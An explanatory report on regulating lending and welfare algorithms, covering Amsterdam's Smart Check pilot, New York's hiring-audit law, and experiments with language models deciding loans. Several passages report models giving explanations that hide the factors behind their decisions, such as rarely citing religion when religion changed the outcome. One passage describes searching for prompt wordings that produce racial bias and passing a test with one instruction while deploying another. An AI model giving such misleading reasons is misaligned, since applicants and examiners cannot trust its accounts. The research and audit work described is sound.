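The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities nearly twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city tested its caseworkers too, which few organisations do, and found that, unlike the model, they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

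To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, reported that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

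The pilot ran in the summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding real errors, though earlier tests had shown a 20 percent improvement in accuracy. The project's manager told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). He wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge ended the project that November. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers without having corrected the bias it had measured in their work.

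The model's readable curves did not reveal the reversal beforehand. Part of the problem came from the training data. More than half the cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. That could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, and a higher cutoff would have helped, but Lighthouse Reports finds the change in bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a 22 percent difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

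It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications. If only the model screened those applications, the city had to compare its results with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

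The reporters also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that correcting it for nationality had made this worse. The city had missed this disparity and said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. An adviser had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave, for example, women with a migration background worse off. Checking every such combination soon leaves too few people in each group, since six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 groups, or about 25 people each in a pilot of this size.

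Amsterdam was unusually open. It gave reporters several versions of the model, which they used to score an invented applicant, and it ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law didn't let it release. Even so, the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required bias tests of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The law covers tools derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so a simple regression can qualify. But the law applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, for example if the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion.

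Employers largely decide for themselves whether they meet that condition, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law. The title of *Null Compliance* (2024) refers to this problem. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies.

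The audits compare selection rates by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum ratio. In 53 percent of them, at least one group's ratio was below 0.8. These figures may not reflect a particular employer's decisions. Auditors may pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, which in some cases consisted of randomly generated scores.

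Missing information was a bigger problem, affecting 83 percent of the audits. Suppose a tool selects half the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6, if none of them were selected, to 1.27, if all of them were. On this assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could really be below 0.8, compared with 28 percent if the missing applicants resembled the others. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

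For tools that give scores, the law bases its ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.25.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller. The city agency responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency. The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the law was still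 in effect in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Many of the audits barely tested any real decisions, so these failures don't show that testing decisions is futile. A similar rule for lenders would need to specify whose applications count, how to treat missing information, which cutoff to use and who checks the results. If Massachusetts had had such a rule, Earnest could hardly have gone years without testing its scorecard.

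### Faults that decisions alone don't reveal

| Fault | What a tester needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Unequal approval rates | Decisions and group labels |
| Exaggerated risk for one group of borrowers | The above, plus predicted risks and repayment records |
| Points for sex, or for a worse payment record | The ability to run the model on invented applicants |
| A proxy behind equal average scores | The formula, applicants' records and group labels |
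| Useful information left out | Training data, including the inputs the developer dropped |
| Biased labels in the training data | The training data and how people labelled it |
| A proxy chosen on purpose | Emails, development records or testimony |

The formula matters most when a lender has changed some applicants' scores to make the groups' averages match. In that case, the search method used by Yeom and colleagues can still find the proxy in a linear formula. They note that the US Supreme Court has ruled that equal results for a group are not a complete defence to a disparate-impact claim. A readable formula also makes it quicker to find inputs that cause problems in combination, since a scorecard with three characteristics has only three pairs to check.

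Using a simple model does not fix biased labels. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model would have learned to flag such applicants, and a test that relied on the same investigators' judgements would have counted many of those flags as correct. Whether the model was a scorecard or a neural network, discovering this would require other people to judge a sample of old cases again without knowing the applicants' nationality.

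## Setting oversight by technique, by impact or by tested behaviour

An agency with 20 examiners and 1,000 lenders to oversee can't re-judge old cases at all of them, so it needs a rule for deciding where to look most closely. It could base that rule on technique, impact or test results. It could also combine them, using impact to set how much oversight a system gets, technique to set which checks the lender has to run, and test results to raise or lower the burden afterwards.

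### What technique tells an examiner in advance

An examiner can easily tell from the file what technique a lender uses, such as a scorecard, before the lender has refused anyone and without knowing the applicants' race. Measuring gaps between groups takes months of decisions, and people can argue at length about impact.

Technique also determines which checks are possible. The three-characteristic scorecard has three bands for late payments, five for income and five for card use, so it can distinguish only 75 kinds of applicant (3 × 5 × 5). An examiner can list them all and see that, with a cutoff of 590, 37 pass and 38 fail. The list shows, for example, that someone with two or more late payments who uses over 30 percent of their card limits fails at any income. A scorecard with 12 characteristics of five bands each has about 244 million combinations, which a computer can still check.

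Nobody can check every combination of inputs to boosted trees with 652 inputs. Even if the trees split each input only once, there would be about 10¹⁹⁶ combinations. A lender can still guarantee some properties, for instance by building the trees so that more debt never raises a score. A language model that reads applications as text is even harder to check, because people can write the same facts in countless ways and the answer may change with the wording.

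The list of the scorecard's 38 failing combinations also has limits, since it doesn't show how many applicants from each group fall into them. If a full check of a scorecard takes almost no effort, that is a reason to require it. A rule that lightened the duties for scorecards by waiving checks would waive the ones that are easiest to do.

### Language models as lenders

Lenders don't normally let a language model decide loans by itself, but researchers have tested what might happen if they did. Their results on accuracy conflict. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open models loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. When they presented each applicant as a plain list of fields and values, no language model beat a basic logistic regression. Rewriting the same facts as sentences, or in other layouts, changed both the accuracy and the gaps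 between men and women. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that a GPT model predicted the outcomes of loans on the US platform LendingClub about as well as machine-learning models built for accuracy. The GPT model did better when its instructions included a machine-learning prediction.

Several experiments found racial gaps in language models' lending recommendations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked language models for a recommendation. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate, and about 22 points higher for the same interest rate. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns. Telling the model to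 "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) later found such instructions much less reliable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, they gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority. The other substituted a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area and left the applicant's finances unchanged. Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The worst case was Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7 percent of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0 percent with the white one.

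Llama's average gap was 12.0 percentage points. It fell to 5.6 with instructions to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, but rose to 14.1 with instructions to act as a fair-lending examiner. For another model, Qwen, an instruction to comply with credit-discrimination law raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The fourth model, Mistral, had almost no gap in refusals and would have passed a test of approval rates. But among the New York applications it refused both with the original Hispanic neighbourhood and with a white one substituted, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic versions and 7.7 percent of the white versions. An applicant can do little with that reason. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

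A lender can't use these gaps to predict its own results, because the models were far smaller than the leading ones, they had no credit scores, and the researchers told them the minority share of each neighbourhood, which a lender could leave out. The disagreement about fairness instructions may come from differences in the models, the signals of race or the wording, so a tester can't assume that an instruction that worked for one model will work for another.

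A model that treats applicants equally under one instruction may not do so under another. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27 percent of those with typically white names and 27.13 percent of those with typically Black names. Under a reworded instruction that never explicitly asked for racial bias, the rates were 37.6 percent for white names and 10.0 percent for Black names. The researchers had searched for instructions that would produce a gap, and the least successful of their four searches found a gap of under two points, so an ordinary lender would be unlikely to find the worst wording by accident. But a lender that wanted to discriminate could search for it, then show an examiner the results from the original instruction.

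Some changes to a prompt make little difference to the results. In an economic test unrelated to lending, *EconEvals* (2025) tried 36 versions of a prompt, with different people's names, on six leading models. The choice of model explained 97.9 percent of the variation in results, and the version of the prompt had no significant effect.

A language model can also respond to features that no scorecard includes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to suggest features that might sway another, then changed each one in up to 2,500 invented loan applications and compared the decisions. Two of the seven models tested approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more applications when the tone was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than those from the majority religion. When changing the religion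 changed its decision, it cited religion as a factor in only 12.4 percent of its written explanations. The racial and gender effects in this study favoured minorities and women, but Bowen's and Agarwal's teams found the reverse for race, so an examiner can't infer the direction of a bias from the technique.

Correcting a language model may also take different tools. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) worried that fairness instructions hide bias without removing it, so they adjusted the models' internal calculations instead. This narrowed the gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by a third on average. A lender needs access to the model's internals to do this, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide.

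An examiner who knows that a lender uses a language model therefore knows to ask for tests with many wordings, a comparison of the reasons given, and new tests whenever the model or its instructions change. She still has to find out what the lender uses the model for, which could be deciding mortgage applications or correcting spelling.

### Avoiding a technique rule by relabelling

Setting oversight by technique can focus the most effort on the wrong models. It would have given lenders only light duties for Earnest's scorecard and for Svea Ekonomi's points for sex and language. It can also discourage lenders from using a complex model that would approve more borrowers who repay.

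A lender could easily avoid a rule that sets stricter oversight for boosted trees than for logistic regression. Suppose its model has 300 boosted trees, each with eight endpoints, and a number attached to each endpoint. An applicant reaches one endpoint in each tree, and the model adds the 300 numbers to get the log-odds of repayment. The lender can turn each endpoint into a yes-or-no input, such as "reaches endpoint 5 of tree 17", and use the endpoint's number as its weight. The result is a logistic regression with 2,400 inputs that makes the same decision for every applicant.

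A regulator can close this loophole for models by classifying the whole calculation, from the raw records to the score. But a lender could still escape the paperwork by replacing a well-tested set of decision trees with a manager's crude rule.

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, give a precedent from farming. EU legislation targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce plants with the same commercially useful traits. These crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law targeted.

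Wang and Barocas conclude that regulators should generally target uses and consequences. They would let technical properties determine the level of scrutiny only if a technology-neutral rule is impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its harms. Lending doesn't meet the first condition, because a regulator can define a loan decision without mentioning software. They mainly discuss computing power, amounts of data and benchmark scores, but their argument that technical rules can be avoided applies equally to a rule based on "logistic regression". That is a reason not to use technique to decide how much scrutiny a system gets, but a regulator could still use it to choose the checks.

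### Setting the level by impact

The main reason to set oversight by impact is that a family refused a mortgage loses the same house whether a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. An agency can set the level of oversight before the lender chooses a technique, and the lender can't lower it by switching techniques. The rule can also cover fixed grounds for refusal and staff overrides, which accounted for several of the allegations against Earnest.

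Impact depends on both the harm to each person and the number of people harmed. A mortgage lender that wrongly refuses 2 percent of 3,000 applicants a year seriously harms 60 people. A lender that wrongly refuses 2 percent of 400,000 applicants for $300 loans harms 8,000 people, most of them slightly, though some needed the money to repair a car they drive to work. No formula establishes how many small harms equal a large one, so the regulator has to decide.

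This design is blunt because it gives a careful mortgage lender the same duties as a careless one, and the level does not specify what either should check. Critics who want the EU's AI Act to be truly risk-based make a related complaint about its list of high-risk uses. They would weigh a system's benefits against its dangers, require evidence for each category, and judge the danger case by case. They argue that the current list can cover a harmless tool for finding duplicate records, whose provider then has to show that an exemption applies.

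The same critics think that predictable software should face lighter duties than software that learns from data, which would again make oversight depend on technique. Predictability is a weak reason for reducing oversight of lending, because the points Svea assigned for sex were entirely predictable. It is a better reason for changing the form of oversight. The Act already allows this, since Article 14 requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

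A lender can avoid a rule based on impact by restructuring its loans or by redescribing what a system does. If heavier duties begin at $1,000, the lender might offer two loans of $900 to a customer who wants $1,800. The regulator can stop this by counting everything a person borrows from the lender within a year. A lender might also call its score a "preliminary assessment" that staff are free to ignore, but the European Commission's draft guidelines already rule this out for credit scoring.

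### Setting the level by test results

Two mortgage lenders can both use logistic regression while only one of them refuses reliable borrowers from a minority. Of the three simple designs, only a rule based on test results treats the two lenders differently. It also gives lenders a reason to look for a fairer model and allows any technique that performs well.

Such a rule needs decisions, group labels and enough applicants, none of which a new lender has. If it gave lighter duties to any lender with "no significant gap", lenders with too few minority applicants to detect a wide gap would often qualify despite having one. A safer rule would grant relief only when the data rule out a large gap, for example when the 95 percent range for the gap lies entirely below five percentage points. With approval rates near 60 percent, a lender that measured no gap would need about 740 applicants from each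 group to qualify, and one that measured a gap of two points would need about 2,050. Small lenders would often have to pool several years of records.

Lenders can change who applies as well as choose convenient data. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B, so the ratio of their approval rates is 0.75. If staff persuade 200 weak applicants from group B not to apply, the lender approves 450 of 800 and the ratio rises to 0.94, though nobody in group B is better off. An agency that also counted enquiries or sent test applicants might notice that staff were discouraging applications.

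The simplest way for a lender to cheat with a language model is to pass the test with one set of instructions and use another with customers. The test result should therefore apply only to the exact model, instructions and format that the lender tested. Companies that rent out models may update them without involving the lender, so the lender would need either a fixed version or a test it can repeat at short notice.

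### Letting each kind of information do a different job

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for uniform technical rules. They would instead regulate how firms manage it. Each firm would have to identify what could go wrong, write a plan to prevent it, test its systems, fix any problems it finds, and open its records to regulators or outside auditors. The "leash" stands for a flexible restraint that, unlike a guardrail, needs a person to keep holding it.

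They would set the strictness of these duties by how a tool works, where a firm uses it and how it has performed. These criteria roughly match technique, impact and test results. They also accept performance tests for AI tools with narrow, well-defined tasks, such as braking a car. Predicting loan repayment is much closer to that kind of task than to open-ended conversation.

Some evidence from outside AI supports this approach. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that linked planning requirements to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, though they caution that good results are never guaranteed. In lending, however, Earnest had a written policy on certifying new criteria but didn't follow it. That policy would have satisfied a rule that required only a plan, so the regulator also has to require particular checks and see the results.

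In the combined design, the regulator sets the starting level of oversight by impact, and the technique determines the checks. A lender with a scorecard would list every combination of bands, or search them by computer. A lender with boosted trees would test pairs of inputs and show that scores never move in the wrong direction. A lender using learned features would test what they reveal about protected characteristics, and a lender using a language model would vary the wording and compare the reasons. Every lender would compare approval rates between groups. The regulator would lower the level by one step if the results were good, and would raise it by one step or require the lender to fix the system if they were bad.

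The strongest argument for this design is that it uses each kind of information for something that information can show. Lenders also gain less from relabelling their models. A lender that presents its decision trees as a logistic regression with 2,400 inputs stays at the same level of oversight. At most it gets an easier set of checks, and the examiner can prevent that by looking at the whole calculation.

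The combined approach takes more work to run than any single test. If each of the 1,000 lenders has five systems and an examiner needs one day to classify each system, the job takes 5,000 working days, while twenty examiners have about 4,400 in a year. Lenders would therefore have to classify their own systems, with the agency checking a sample. They would have a strong incentive to understate impact, because the other requirements depend on it. The one-step limit on test results must also apply in total rather than per year. Otherwise, a lender that passed its tests every year could keep lowering the level of oversight until a mortgage model had almost none.

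### Computing power and perplexity

Regulators of the most advanced AI models face a harder version of this choice. Wang and Barocas point out that a general-purpose model has no single use whose stakes regulators could assess, which leaves them with technical measures. The EU's AI Act uses computing power, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of the model's internal weights times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold, while 17 trillion fragments would put it just above. Developers can therefore plan their training to stay below the threshold, and newer methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, though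 the Commission can revise the threshold.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI measures perplexity on private computer code, before the later stages of training (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for safeguards before each step up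 in ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on early training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability because of later training. Under a perplexity limit, an AI company could move complexity to a stage after the one the regulator examines, much as a lender moves it to an earlier stage by hiding a neural network behind a logistic regression.

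### Five systems under the four designs

To compare the designs, suppose a regulator has three levels of oversight and five systems to place. All the test results here are invented.

- **A mortgage scorecard** approves group B at 0.75 times group A's rate, and an equally accurate card would raise the ratio to 0.85.
- **A fixed rule** refuses any mortgage applicant with two or more late payments. It excludes 6 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B.
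- **Boosted trees** decide loans of $300. Approval rates are equal among 5,000 applicants from each group, and predicted risks match repayments in both.
- **A logistic regression on learned features** decides car loans. Approval rates and predictions look equally good for men and women, but a further check finds that the features reveal an applicant's sex.
- **A language model** drafts marketing text, and reviewers find no false claims in 1,000 drafts.

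| System | By technique | By impact | By test results | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage scorecard | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Fixed refusal rule | None | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Boosted trees, $300 loans | Heavy | Medium | Light | Light |
| Regression on learned features | Light by final formula, heavy by whole calculation | Heavy | Light | Heavy until the lender explains the link to sex |
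| Language model, marketing | Heavy | Light | Light | Light |

Oversight levels set by technique differ from those set by impact for nearly every system. If the agency went by technique, it would spend much of its time on a language model that refuses nobody and none on a rule that refuses 15 percent of a group. The combination gives the same level as impact for four of the five systems, so it mainly adds the choice of checks. For the fifth, the small-loan trees, it lowers the level because they did well in a large test. It would have raised the level to heavy if they had done badly.

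Knowing the technique helps most with the regression on learned features. Ordinary tests of approvals and repayments find nothing wrong, but an examiner who knows how the lender made the inputs would also ask what they contain. Finding that they reveal sex wouldn't prove discrimination, since ordinary application data can also reveal a great deal about people. The lender could run the Federal Reserve's proxy test, with sex in place of race, and see whether the scores change. If they barely changed, the regression could drop to medium.

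If a sample of 1,000 drafts from the marketing model contains no false claims, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but only for requests like those in the sample. The lender should repeat the review after changing the model or its instructions. A change of use is a bigger danger. If staff began asking the same model which enquiries deserved a call back, it would be helping to decide who gets credit, and its impact would rise. An examiner who classified models by technique would see no difference, and last month's test of marketing drafts would not cover the new use. The regulator would find out only if the lender had to report new uses as well as new models.
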